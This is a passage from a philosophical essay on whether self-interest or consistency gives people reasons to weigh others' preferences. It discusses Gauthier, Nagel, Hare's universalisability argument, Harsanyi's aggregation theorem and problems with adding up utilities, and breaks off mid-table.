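Derek Parfit thought we would do better still by seeming trustworthy and cheating whenever it benefited us. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) reports Gauthier's answer that we are too translucent to keep up the pretence. This may be true of most people, but then our reason to be honest depends on our being poor liars. A skilled liar, or someone nobody dares to question, would do better by pretending.

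Parfit's main objection applies even if nobody can pretend. He argued that it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. In one of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees this and realises that threats are now useless. Taking the drug was rational. But while insane, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier's view implies that burning them is rational too, since it results from a disposition that was good for the man to have, but Parfit found this hard to believe.

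In another example, two people are stranded on a desert island, and one regularly threatens to set off a bomb to make the other his slave. The other protects himself by becoming disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that it would be rational to refuse and die. He later held that people need not act on a disposition once they learn that acquiring it has made their lives go worse. Parfit replied that a disposition might have saved someone's life years ago and still be about to kill him, so what should matter is whether it is useful now. But by that standard, Gauthier can no longer show that people should keep all their promises. Being trustworthy helps Rosa while she is negotiating with Karl, but once he has done his share, it may only make her worse off.

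Gauthier's argument also has a more modest use. Suppose Rosa makes herself trustworthy because it benefits her, and comes to care about keeping her word. She then has a reason to clear the ditch even if Karl would never know, because doing so serves something she wants. This needs no new theory of rationality, but it assumes that people can come to care about their promises. The philosopher Jean Hampton doubted that self-interested cooperators could do this without some natural inclination to morality. Binmore is also sceptical about inner commitment, and points out that nearly all subjects who play the prisoner's dilemma for money in laboratories end up defecting after about ten rounds. But if the players cannot see or talk to each other, we can learn little from such experiments about how well people detect honesty.

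### Those who have nothing to offer

Whether or not Gauthier's argument succeeds, it applies only to people who have something to gain from each other. A farmer can take a hen's eggs, and later her life, without her agreement. People alive today can bury waste that will poison a river in 300 years, and the people who drink from it then will be unable to retaliate. In both cases, the stronger party can take all 10 units. Eggers writes in *Applied ethics* that critics often raise this objection on behalf of children, disabled people, future generations and animals. The theory does not tell anyone to mistreat them, but the bargain gives no one a reason to treat them well, so only people who already care about them have one.

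Some contractarians reply that fewer people are powerless than it seems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Lawrence Becker's argument that many disabled people can contribute, or could with suitable support, so everyone gains by including them. For those who cannot, he proposed a social insurance scheme that anyone might one day need. But healthy people know they are healthy. If a healthy person has a 1% chance of needing care that costs £100,000, she has a self-interested reason to pay about £1,000 for cover, or somewhat more if she dislikes risk. Someone who already needs the care would claim the full £100,000, so the healthy would do better to set up their own scheme without that person. They would agree to equal premiums if they did not know who was healthy, but a contractarian has to explain why they should ignore what they know.

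Another reply relies on the concern some bargainers already have for others. In an example based on Andrew Cohen's work, Bob will make an agreement with Jane only if she also accepts duties towards his dog, Rosko. Jane doesn't care about dogs, but she wants the agreement, so she now has a reason not to harm Rosko. The same arrangement could protect children through their parents, and perhaps the next generation or two through their grandparents. It doesn't protect a stray dog that nobody loves, and it protects people who will live centuries from now only if a bargainer happens to care about them.

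It also puts those who care at a disadvantage. Bob has to use some of his bargaining power for Rosko, which leaves less for himself. Susan Dimock warned that counting such concern lets others exploit people for it, especially women, whom most cultures train from childhood to put others first. A mother who will accept almost any terms so long as her disabled son is safe will get poor terms. Gauthier avoided this by leaving concern for others out of the bargain, but that removes the son's only protection. Contractarians therefore have to choose between exposing carers to exploitation and leaving the people they care for unprotected.

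Binmore's theory seems more promising, because it gives people a reason to see things from each other's point of view. He thinks fairness evolved to help people settle on one of the many agreements that are stable when people deal with each other repeatedly. Two foragers who don't know which of them will come home hungry have reason to agree to share food. Binmore suggests that people later extended this way of thinking by imagining that they might turn out to be someone else. This requires what he calls empathetic preferences, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. For example, Karl might prefer being himself with a toothache to being Rosa with a broken leg.

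A person can have an empathetic preference without an other-regarding one. Karl can make that judgement accurately and not care that Rosa has broken her leg. Binmore explains fair behaviour by the punishments that sustain repeated cooperation. He reports that the hunter-gatherer societies that survived into the twentieth century shared food, especially meat, very equally, but that their members secretly hoarded it when they thought they could get away with it. In his published reply to the lecture, the economist Robert Sugden doubted that people need to imagine being each other at all. Drivers at a crossroads let whoever arrived first go ahead because they have learned to expect it. On both accounts, a rule survives because people do worse by breaking it, so neither gives the strong a reason to be fair to those who cannot punish them.

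Binmore's account of how people compare gains leads to the same limit. He thinks people call a division fair when each person's gain is proportional to how worthy their society considers that person in the situation, which may depend on such things as need, effort and ability. Suppose Adam can secure 4 of the 10 units alone, Eve can secure nothing, and their society considers him twice as worthy as her. He gets 4 of the remaining 6 units and she gets 2, so they end up with 8 and 2. Binmore argues that such judgements of worth shift over time until the fair split matches the one Nash's theory predicts, in this case 7 and 3. Eve gains from the change, but Adam keeps the 4 units he could have secured without her. If he could secure all 10, there would be no gains to divide, and Eve would get nothing however worthy her society considered her.

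## Whether consistency requires weighing other people's preferences

A bargain protects people only from those who need or fear them. An argument from consistency could protect everyone, because even the most powerful person treats her own needs as reasons. When Maya has a heavy suitcase of her own, she thinks her aching arms are a reason to put it down, and perhaps a reason for a passer-by to help. It seems arbitrary for her to deny that the man's difficulty gives anyone else a reason to help him. Thomas Nagel and R. M. Hare tried to show that denying this is also inconsistent with things she already thinks.

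### Nagel on other people and one's own future

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel defended altruism by comparing it with prudence. Suppose Maya is moving to Lisbon next spring and will need to speak Portuguese there, but grammar bores her and she has no desire to prepare yet. Most people would say that her future need gives her a reason to start learning now. Nagel thought that anyone who denied this would be forgetting that the present is only one time among others. In his view, a person who thinks that other people's needs give her no reasons makes a similar mistake, because she is only one person among others who are equally real.

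His argument uses a distinction that Korsgaard (1993) explains in *The Reasons We Can Share*. If each person has a reason to promote her own happiness, that reason is agent-relative, so Maya's happiness gives Maya a reason but gives the man none. If each person has a reason to promote anyone's happiness, the reason is agent-neutral, so Maya's happiness gives both of them a reason. Nagel argued that every agent-relative reason has an agent-neutral counterpart.

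Suppose a stranger is standing on Maya's broken toe, an example that Ayars (2024) uses in *An Explanation of the Essential Publicity of Practical Reasons*. Maya would resent this as well as dislike it, and resenting it involves thinking that he has a reason to step off. The reason is that he is hurting her. It cannot be that she is Maya, since he doesn't know who she is. So she must think that a person's pain gives anyone causing it a reason to stop. She therefore has a reason to step off when she stands on someone else's toe.

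An egoist can reply that everyone has a reason to avoid his or her own pain, and that pain gives no other reasons. This principle applies to everybody without singling her out, but "own" refers to whoever is acting. It gives Maya a reason to pull her foot free, but gives the stranger no reason to move unless she makes trouble for him. If Maya is an egoist, she can accept that he is as real as she is and that his reasons matter to him exactly as hers matter to her. She can shove him, or wish he would go away as she might wish the rain would stop, but she can't resent him, because she can't think he is ignoring a reason. Most people would find it hard to feel this way, but the view is consistent.

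The comparison with the future doesn't remove this difficulty. Maya can say that she should learn Portuguese because she will be the one living in Lisbon and benefiting from the work. If she carries a stranger's suitcase, somebody else benefits. If she has no good answer to why it should matter that the person in Lisbon will be her, that may cast doubt on prudence rather than support altruism. *Revisiting Nagel on altruism* (2005) concludes that Nagel's argument fails and that any argument of its kind must fail.

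Nagel later gave up part of his conclusion. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he wrote that someone who longs to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to climb it without anyone else having a reason to help. Similarly, a man's wish for the university to put up a statue of him after his death does not give everyone a reason to build it. As Korsgaard explains, Nagel thought a person has authority to decide what is good or bad in her own experience and living conditions, but not how the rest of the world should be. He still believed that pain, basic needs and freedom give everyone reasons.

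On Nagel's later view, Maya may have a reason to help the man because his back hurts, but not simply because he would prefer his suitcase to be upstairs. This is a significant change for a preference-based ethics, because it means that only some preferences give other people reasons, and we cannot tell which ones from their strength.

Other philosophers have defended the weaker conclusion that one person's reason to do something is always a reason for everyone else not to interfere. This would give Maya a reason not to block the stairs, but no reason to carry anything. Ayars grants that an egoist who rejects even this conclusion does not seem confused about what a reason is, but argues that she is still committed to accepting it. On Ayars's account, judging that the man should take the stairs is a kind of decision, made on his behalf, that he take them. If Maya makes this judgement and then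 stands in his way, she is working against her own decision. But Maya could deny that her judgement is such a decision. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, for example, treats it as a plan for what to do if she were in the man's position, and such a plan does not determine how she should treat him.

### Hare's argument from the meaning of "ought"

The English philosopher R. M. Hare based his argument on the word "ought". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* describes two properties of moral judgements that he relied on throughout his career. In his view, moral judgements are prescriptive, so anyone who sincerely says she ought to do something wants, above all else, to do it. They are also universal, so they apply to every situation with the same general features, whoever is in it.

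In Hare's early example, from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), Ann owes Brian money, Brian owes Carol money, and the law lets creditors send their debtors to prison. If Brian says that he ought to send Ann to prison, he must accept that Carol ought to send him there too, which he is unlikely to want. Hare thought the argument worked even if Brian had no debts, because Brian would still have to accept going to prison in an imaginary case where he was in Ann's position.

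In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare developed this into an argument for preference utilitarianism, on which Peter Singer relied in his early work. Suppose Leo can park his car only if he moves a stranger's bicycle. In Hare's version the cyclist minds only slightly, but suppose that Leo's preference for parking has a strength of 3 and her preference that nobody touch the bicycle has a strength of 5. Like Hare, we can assume for now that it is possible to compare the two. Leo then reasons as follows:

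1. If he says that he ought to move the bicycle, he prescribes moving it in every situation like this one. That includes an imaginary situation in which he is the cyclist, with her temperament and her dislike of people touching her things.
2. To decide rationally whether to accept this prescription, he must know what it would be like to be in her position.
3. If he fully knows what it would be like, he now has a preference of strength 5 that nobody move the bicycle if he is the cyclist.
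4. He therefore has a preference of strength 3 for moving it and one of strength 5 against. Both are his, so he should weigh them as he would if the bicycle belonged to him and moving it were a nuisance. The second is stronger, so he concludes that he ought to leave the bicycle alone.

If the cyclist's preference had a strength of only 2, Leo would conclude that he ought to move the bicycle. When more people are involved, he imagines being each of them in turn. According to Hare, he will always reach the same conclusion as a preference utilitarian. He can do so without being kind, as long as he knows the facts, thinks clearly and uses "ought" in its moral sense.

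### From imagining a preference to having one

The argument depends most on step 3, where knowledge of someone else's preference turns into a preference of Leo's own. Gibbard named the principle behind this step Conditional Reflection. Rabinowicz (2009) states it in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* as the requirement that if I fully know what I would prefer in a hypothetical case, I must now have a preference about that case with the same direction and strength. Without this principle, Leo could understand the cyclist's annoyance perfectly and still want somebody to move the bicycle, even for the case where he is in her place.

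The principle requires Leo to care about what would happen to himself if he were the cyclist, which is different from caring about the cyclist. Even the ideally coherent Caligula could accept this, since he would presumably hate to be one of his own victims. Hare needs the universal "ought" to connect this self-concern to concern for anyone else.

Hare thought that the principle followed from the meaning of "I". On his view, calling someone "I" both describes that person and expresses concern for what they want, so when Leo thinks of the cyclist in the imaginary case as himself, he takes her side to some extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry tests this with Napoleon, who wanted to win at Waterloo. If Hare is right, anyone who fully understands Napoleon's desire must give some weight to his winning in the imaginary case where she is Napoleon. It is hard to see why logic should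 settle what she wants for that case when it doesn't settle what she wants for other possible situations.

Imagination may also give Leo less than Hare's argument requires. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) point out that sympathy might require only that we share someone's feelings, without coming to value what that person values. So Leo might share the cyclist's irritation and still see no value in leaving the bicycle where it is. Many preferences also involve no feeling that Leo could share. The cyclist may go all afternoon without thinking about her bicycle and still strongly prefer that nobody touch it.

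Rabinowicz raises a different objection. Someone may know that he would enjoy hurting people if he were a sadist without now wanting to hurt people in that case. He may well hope that somebody would stop him. Rabinowicz suggests restricting the principle to preferences that a person does not regard as corrupt or irrational, and treating it as a requirement of rationality rather than a truth about the word "I". The restricted principle would still apply to the cyclist's preference, which is reasonable.

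It is hard to decide which preferences to exclude. If Leo can exclude any preference he considers irrational, he might exclude the cyclist's because he thinks nobody should care so much about a bicycle. Hare thought rational people try to satisfy their idealised preferences. Idealising might correct the cyclist's preference if she wrongly believes Leo will damage her bicycle, but it would not exclude Caligula's preferences, because he makes no mistakes. To exclude his cruelty while keeping the cyclist's attachment to her bicycle, we seem to need a standard that does not come from anyone's preferences.

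### Whether the preferences conflict

The argument has a gap even if Conditional Reflection is true. As the philosophers G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson pointed out, Leo's two preferences are about different situations. He wants to move the bicycle in the actual world, and he wants nobody to move it in an imaginary world where he is the cyclist. If he moves it, he satisfies the first preference without frustrating the second, because the imaginary world does not exist. By contrast, someone whose own bicycle is in the way of her own car has both preferences about the actual world, so she can't satisfy both.

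Hare could answer that Leo has not yet reached a moral judgement, because he needs a single prescription for both situations. Leo can try applying his preference for moving the bicycle to the imaginary case, where an opposing preference of strength 5 outweighs it. This gives the right result for two people but can go wrong with three. In Rabinowicz's example, a lecturer wants to cycle to work on a beautiful day, while two students waiting for him would rather he drove. His preference has a strength of 4, and theirs have strengths of 3 and 2. A preference utilitarian would tell him to drive, because 3 and 2 add up to more than 4. But when he imagines being each student in turn, he weighs his preference for cycling against only one opposing preference at a time, and his is stronger in both cases.

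Persson suggested that the lecturer should pretend not to know which of the three people he is, much as Harsanyi's impartial observer does. But Hare wanted people to reason from what they know. Rabinowicz adds that someone who only pretends to accept the premises has no reason to actually accept the conclusion.

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg had proposed another solution. The lecturer begins with three different preferences about cycling, one for each position he imagines, and should revise them as little as possible to make them all the same. If we measure a revision by the sum of the squared changes, the smallest revision takes him to the average of the three. If we just add up the changes, the result can be different. In the table, positive numbers are preferences for the action and negative numbers are preferences against it. The last row is another of Rabinowicz's examples.

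| Case | Starting preferences | Result with squared changes | Result with simple changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | +3, −5 | −1 | Anything from −5 to +3 |
| Lecturer | +4, −3, −2 | −1/3 | −2 |
| Third case | +6, 0, −3 | +1 | 0 |

The average always has the same sign as the total, so the squared measure agrees with preference utilitarianism. The simple measure doesn't settle whether Leo should move the bicycle. In the third case it gives 0, and would still give 0 if the first person's preference had a strength of 600. Someone who used the simple measure would have uniform preferences and would treat every position alike, so consistency does not rule it out. Rabinowicz also finds it puzzling that utilitarians should need the squared measure, because it gives extra weight to large changes, which looks like a concern for fairness that utilitarians do not share.

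Rabinowicz also considers Daniel Elstein's suggestion to turn each of the lecturer's preferences into a separate moral consideration that applies in all three situations. The lecturer could then add them up to get 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he should drive. This is the utilitarian answer, but Rabinowicz does not know what justifies the first step. The lecturer needs a reason to treat a preference about an imaginary case as a consideration in the actual one, which Hare's argument also failed to provide.

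Zeno Vendler thought there was no gap to fill, because he held that a person who imagines being someone else is imagining the actual situation from another point of view, so the preferences really do conflict. Rabinowicz replies that this undermines Conditional Reflection, which gets its plausibility from people's concern for themselves. Leo's self-concern applies if he imagines himself in the cyclist's circumstances, but that situation does not exist. Self-concern gives him no reason to care about the cyclist if he is instead imagining the actual situation from her point of view.

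### The amoralist and the fanatic

Suppose Leo says, "I'm not claiming that I ought to move the bicycle. I'm just going to move it." Hare accepted that his argument does not apply to an amoralist, someone who declines to make moral judgements. As an amoralist, Leo can no longer say that a stranger ought not to scratch his car, but he can still call the police and threaten to sue.

Hare thought that people usually do better for themselves by being moral. This may be true, but it gives Leo the same kind of reason as a bargain does, which he loses whenever he can safely ignore other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also questions whether the rationality of a way of reasoning should depend on what a word means. Leo could use a different word that recommends actions without requiring him to imagine being anyone else. Hare answered that people who change the meanings of their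 words also change the questions they are asking. But Leo wants to know what to do, and it isn't obvious that he has to ask that question in moral terms.

A fanatic makes moral judgements, but he holds an ideal so firmly that he would sacrifice his own interests to it. Suppose Brian believes that debtors deserve prison and would be willing to go there himself if he were in Ann's position. In 1963 Hare admitted that his argument could not move such a person. He later argued that an ideal is just another preference and should be weighed by its strength. If Brian's ideal has a strength of 20 and Ann's wish to stay out of prison has a strength of 50, Brian will acquire an equally strong wish when he fully imagines being her. He could then keep to his ideal only by giving it extra weight because it is his. Hare's argument would favour a fanatic whose ideal outweighed everyone else's preferences,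 but he thought such people were improbable. The encyclopedia article *Hare, Richard M. (1919–2002)* describes him as having invented a conceptual truth to dispose of the fanatic, so that only amoralists could avoid utilitarianism.

But Brian can reject Hare's premise. He might say that in Ann's position he would be desperate to stay out of prison, but would be wrong to want that. He still wants to be sent to prison in that case. A decent person takes the same attitude to what he would want if he were a sadist. If Hare lets the decent person disown a hypothetical preference, he needs a further reason not to let Brian do the same.

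People with weak preferences can together outweigh Ann, even if none of them is a fanatic. If 60 townspeople each have a preference of strength 1 that debtors go to prison, their preferences add up to 60, and hers is 50. Any one of them alone would have to give way to her, but by Hare's method they ought to send her to prison. Hare was inclined to give weight to all preferences, including preferences about how other people live.

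### What people commit themselves to

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard agrees that consistency alone cannot make one person share another's reasons, but in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) she argues that reasons are shared by their nature, as meanings are. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there could not be a language that only one person could understand, and Korsgaard thinks that reasons cannot be essentially private either. If the man at the station calls out to Maya, she cannot hear his words as mere noise. If she walks on, she is ignoring him, and she will probably feel that she owes him an excuse, which Korsgaard takes as a sign that he has given her a reason. The main objection is that Maya can understand his reason without having it herself, just as a chess player can understand why her opponent wants to take her queen. *Wittgenstein, Korsgaard and the Publicity of Reasons*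 (2015) argues that Wittgenstein's view of meaning works against Korsgaard's project, and Ayars reports that philosophers have widely rejected Korsgaard's argument.

Consistency does constrain people who make claims on others. Suppose Maya once struggled up the same stairs on crutches, resented everyone who hurried past, and thought that strangers had a reason to help a person in difficulty. Unless she can point to a relevant difference between the two cases, she must accept that she has a reason to help the man. It is not enough that somebody else now needs the help. She could also become consistent by deciding that nobody had any reason to help her and that her resentment was a mistake. Few people are willing to do that, which may be why asking them "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" is often effective.

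This does not settle how much weight Maya should give to the man's needs. If she thinks strangers should help when it is almost no trouble to them, she has to apply that standard to herself, but she need not add up everyone's preferences. Someone who believes in self-reliance, and neither asks for help nor resents going without it, can consistently give other people's difficulties very little weight. Daskal (2019), in *Rethinking Hare's Analysis of Moral Thinking*, similarly argues that a restricted version of Hare's argument constrains moral judgements in important ways but does not by itself lead to utilitarianism.

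Even these constraints don't apply to a person who makes no claims on others. The indifferent woman who walks past the drowning child would want to be saved if she fell into the pond herself. But she can want this without thinking that a passer-by would have a reason to save her, so she can leave the child to drown without contradicting herself.

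## Adding up everyone's preferences

Hare assumed that anyone who weighs other people's preferences properly will add them up. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025), John Stuart Mill and Sidgwick also took this step for granted. The step needs an argument, because we could instead multiply people's gains, as Nash did, or look only at whoever gains least. In the 1950s John Harsanyi offered two arguments for adding, and both rely on how people rank gambles.

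### Harsanyi's theorem

Suppose someone wants to rank outcomes on behalf of a whole group. Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, makes three assumptions:

1. Each member's own preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so each member has a utility scale.
2. The ranking on behalf of the group meets the same conditions.
3. If at least one member prefers A to B and nobody prefers B to A, the group ranking puts A above B.

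Economists call the third assumption the Pareto condition. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use, the group ranking must also be indifferent wherever every member is indifferent. It follows that the group ranking maximises a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, where every weight a is greater than 0.

To see why, imagine a grandmother planning a holiday for Nora and Sam. Each child would most like to go to the sea and least like to stay at home, so on each child's scale the sea gets 1 and home gets 0. Nora gives the lake 0.6, and Sam gives the mountains 0.5. On the grandmother's scale, sending both children to the sea gets 1 and leaving both at home gets 0. She wants to score sending Nora to the lake and Sam to the mountains, so she considers two ways of letting a coin decide.

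| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Linked toss | Nora to the lake, Sam to the mountains | Both at home |
| Either-or toss | Nora to the lake, Sam at home | Nora at home, Sam to the mountains |

Both tosses give Nora an even chance of the lake and Sam an even chance of the mountains, so each child is indifferent between the tosses. By the Pareto condition, their grandmother must be too. The linked toss is worth half her number for sending both children, since leaving both at home counts as 0. The either-or toss is worth half her number for sending only Nora to the lake plus half her number for sending only Sam to the mountains. Since the two tosses are worth the same to her, her number for sending both children is the sum of her numbers for sending each one alone.

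She can get both from the children's own scales. Let a be the number she gives to sending only Nora to the sea, and b the number she gives to sending only Sam there. Nora is indifferent between the lake and a 60% chance of the sea, and Sam stays home either way, so sending only Nora to the lake gets 0.6a. Similarly, sending only Sam to the mountains gets 0.5b. The answer is 0.6a + 0.5b, a sum of the children's utilities with weights a and b. Harsanyi also offers a fourth assumption, that the ranking treats everyone alike, which makes the weights equal.

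A grandmother who dislikes unequal treatment might object to the comparison of the two tosses. The either-or toss always sends one child and leaves the other at home, while with the linked toss both go or both stay. The Pareto condition forbids her to care about this difference unless the children do. Some philosophers accept the condition for outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles, and the proof fails if the condition doesn't apply to gambles.

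### The impartial observer

Harsanyi's other argument starts from a millionaire who prefers capitalism because under socialism he would probably be a badly paid official. According to Harsanyi, this is only a personal preference. It would be a moral judgement if the man assumed he had an equal chance of being anyone in either society, and imagined having each person's tastes and upbringing as well as their income. In a society of n people, each position then has a probability of 1/n, so a rational observer chooses the society with the highest average utility, (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)/n.

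John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to reach a different conclusion, because the people in his version choose the society where the worst-off person does best. Suppose the three members of one society have utilities of 12, 10 and 3, and the three members of another have 6, 6 and 5. Harsanyi's observer chooses the first society because its average utility is higher (8.3 against 5.7). Rawls's people choose the second because its worst-off member has 5 rather than 3. Harsanyi thought Rawls's rule was a highly irrational way to deal with risk.

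Neither of Harsanyi's arguments gives Maya a reason to carry the suitcase. The observer has agreed to ignore who he is, but Maya knows she is the one with the free hand. The theorem assumes that somebody already has a ranking on behalf of everyone, and Maya could try using her own preferences as that ranking. In 1955 Harsanyi required only that the group ranking be indifferent wherever everyone is indifferent. Since "everyone" includes Maya, her own preferences meet this condition, with a weight of 1 on her utility and 0 on everybody else's. To give the man a positive weight, we have to require her to prefer what he prefers whenever nobody else objects. That would require her to care about him a little, and she doesn't.

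Harsanyi accepted this limit. He thought people have moral preferences as well as personal ones, but that the moral ones may have little influence on everyday behaviour. He also thought Kant was wrong to believe that anyone who listens to reason must obey morality. In his view, we can prove only what people should do if they want to serve the common interests of humanity. He did not consider this a serious setback, because moral discussion has always depended on some shared commitments. His arguments are for someone who already wants to help everybody and has to decide between them.

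### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Even for such a person, Harsanyi's theorem leaves it unclear what to add up. Amartya Sen called it "primarily a representation theorem". The utilities in the formula come from people's rankings of gambles, and Sen saw no reason to think these utilities measure how well people's lives go.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the problem by supposing that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Two people could each have a welfare of 5, or one could have 10 and the other 0.

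| | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 10 | √5 + √5 = 4.47 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | √10 + √0 = 3.16 |

Someone who adds up welfare is indifferent between these outcomes, while someone who adds up utilities prefers the equal one. Both could satisfy all of Harsanyi's assumptions if utility and welfare were the same thing, but if utility is the square root of welfare, only the person who adds up utilities satisfies them. Her view is called prioritarianism because it gives extra weight to gains for people who are badly off.

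The square root also describes a person who is cautious about risks to her own welfare. She would rather have a welfare of 4 for certain than an even chance of 10 or 0, because √4 is 2 and half of √10 is only 1.58. If this caution is reasonable, the theorem supports prioritarianism. The theorem supports adding up welfare only if people should be neutral about risks to their welfare. Few people would risk everything for an even chance of doubling how well their lives go.

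The economist John Weymark made a related objection, that even the adding may result only from how we choose to represent preferences as numbers. Fleurbaey and Mongin explain in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (2015) that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern only the order in which people rank things, including gambles. We could therefore replace each positive utility U with its square, V, which keeps the same order. The group ranking given by U₁ + U₂ is then given by √V₁ + √V₂, which is not a plain sum of the new numbers. We usually choose U because it makes expected utility easy to calculate, which is not evidence that U measures anything morally important.

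Harsanyi replied that people's attitudes to risk have explanations, such as how much they want what they could gain. Suppose a man pays $5 for a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1,000, when a fair price would be $1. He may badly need the $1,000 for a deposit on a car. If someone risks her life to escape a government that has barred her from university, we can be fairly sure that education matters a great deal to her. These are good reasons to treat risky choices as evidence of what people care about. But two people who care equally about a car might still differ in how much they dislike taking chances, and their choices would reflect that too.

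Fleurbaey and Mongin defend Harsanyi in another way. They imagine a traditional utilitarian who already ranks risk-free outcomes by total welfare, which she measures without using gambles. They assume she can extend her ranking to gambles and still meet Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, they prove that her measures of welfare must also work as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. They also prove that anyone else who meets the conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of those measures. Someone who shares Sen's doubts can reject the assumption about gambles. It is false in the square-root case, where nobody can both respect people's caution and rank risk-free outcomes by total welfare.

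### Comparing one person's preferences with another's

Someone who wants to satisfy preferences rather than promote welfare may not mind if utilities don't measure welfare. But she still has to decide how much weight to give one person's utilities relative to another's. Suppose Ines and Joel share an office and disagree about the window.

| | Window open | Window closed |
|---|---|---|
| Ines | 4 | 1 |
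| Joel | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 8 |
| Total if we multiply Ines's numbers by 10 | 42 | 17 |

The unit of Ines's scale is arbitrary, but changing it makes the total favour opening the window instead of closing it. Adding 10 to both of her numbers would make no difference, because it would raise both totals equally. Harsanyi's assumption of equal treatment doesn't help until we have chosen a scale, since equal weights give one answer when her numbers are 4 and 1 and the opposite answer when they are 40 and 10. Mongin (1994) reports that Sen wanted a theorem in which individual utilities had an independent meaning and the weights did not vary.

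Harsanyi thought we compare people by imagining ourselves in their position, with their tastes, education and background. Someone who hates fish should not judge a fish lover's dinner by her own tastes. Once we allow for such differences, he argued, it is reasonable to assume that other people react much as we would. He admitted that no observation could test this assumption, but pointed out that we make a similar one when we believe that other people have feelings. But Ines can be certain that Joel has feelings and still not know whether he minds the cold more than she minds the stuffiness.

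We could instead score everyone's best outcome as 1 and everyone's worst outcome as 0. Someone who hardly cares what happens to them would then count as much as someone who cares passionately about everything. Other proposals try to measure welfare directly, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe several.

| Method | What we would measure | What we would have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Noticeable differences | The number of barely detectable steps between two levels of pleasure | Each step is worth the same to everyone |
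| Physical measurement | Hormone levels or the firing of neurons | The same reading always means the same welfare |
| Time trade-off | How many years in one condition are as good as one year in a better one | Welfare adds up over a life |
| Person trade-off | How many people in one condition are as good as one person in a better one | Welfare adds up across people |
| Comparing changes | Whether one change is better than another | We can rank changes as well as outcomes |

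The person trade-off cannot support Harsanyi's conclusion, because it already assumes that we should add up welfare. Comparing changes requires the fewest assumptions, but if Ines compares only changes in her own life, she gets a more precise scale for herself that still has no connection to Joel's.

Harsanyi also pointed out that if a family has one nut left at the end of a trip, somebody has to decide who needs it most, and it would be silly for everyone to go hungry because of philosophical scruples. Anyone who combines people's preferences, including a company that trains an AI system on many people's ratings, has to use some scale. But Ines and Joel's preferences about the window do not determine which one. The choice must rest on some further fact about them or on the judgement of whoever adds up the preferences.

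### Counting a child one and a half times

Even if we solve this problem and can compare everyone's numbers, adding up preferences can still give odd results when people care about each other. Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, gives an example that we can apply to a mother and her son. The son's utility is his own welfare, and the mother's is her own welfare plus half of his. She can spend some money either on an operation for herself or on music school for him.

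| | Operation | Music school |
|---|---|---|
| Son's welfare | 2 | 6 |
| Mother's welfare | 7 | 2 |
| Total welfare | 9 | 8 |
| Son's utility | 2 | 6 |
| Mother's utility | 7 + 1 = 8 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Total utility | 10 | 11 |

Total welfare is higher with the operation, but total utility is higher with the music school. The son's welfare counts fully in his own utility and half in his mother's, so it counts 1.5 times in the total, while hers counts once. The mother would choose the operation, which gives her a utility of 8 rather than 5. Going by total utility would overrule her because her concern for her son gives his welfare extra weight.

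Ng concludes that we should add up welfare instead. Someone who thinks that preferences are what matter could reply that two people want the boy to do well, and we should count both preferences, as we do when two people want a park. But this reply has an unattractive consequence, because it would give a boy with two parents like this one a weight of 2 and an orphan a weight of 1.

The problem gets worse if people care about each other's utility rather than each other's welfare. Suppose each member of a couple has a utility equal to his or her own welfare plus half the other's utility. If their total welfare is T and their total utility is S, then S = T + 0.5S, so S = 2T. The couple counts twice as much as two people with the same welfare who live alone. If each cared about the other's utility as much as his or her own welfare, then S = T + S, which has no solution unless T is 0.

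Ng would still count some of the effects of caring about other people. He distinguishes minding about them, which changes how happy we are, from being concerned for them, which changes only what we prefer. This is close to Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment. Ng would count Bill's distress at the old man standing in his flooded cellar, because it makes Bill's own life worse, but not Cora's belief that neighbours should help each other, because the old man's welfare is already in the total. He also imagines drawing lots to decide which of two women will die. If one has a large and loving family, most people would hope that she survives, because her death would cause more grief. So Ng's rule gives an orphan the same weight as any other child, but it still leaves people whom nobody would miss at a disadvantage.

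### Sadists who never find out

Hostile preferences cause more serious trouble. Suppose 1,001 sadists each have a weak preference that a certain prisoner be in agony, though they will never find out whether he is. If we torture him, each sadist's utility goes up by 0.1 and the prisoner's goes down by 100. Since 1,001 × 0.1 is 100.1, the total goes up by 0.1, and a preference utilitarian should conclude that we ought to torture him. If the prisoner's loss were 1,000 instead, it would take 10,001 sadists to outweigh it.

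Harsanyi's impartial observer would also choose the torture if he used these numbers. He would have a 1,001 in 1,002 chance of being a sadist and gaining 0.1, and a 1 in 1,002 chance of being the prisoner and losing 100, so his expected gain would be about 0.0001.

To avoid such conclusions, Harsanyi proposed leaving out all clearly antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed leaving out a larger group, which he called external preferences. As Ng reports, these are preferences about the goods and opportunities that other people should have. Dworkin worried that if we count them, how well a person does will depend partly on whether others like or respect him. Harsanyi later came to a similar view and suggested excluding kind external preferences as well as hostile ones.

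These proposals, and Ng's proposal to count only welfare, treat some cases differently:

| | Leave out antisocial preferences | Leave out external preferences | Count only welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
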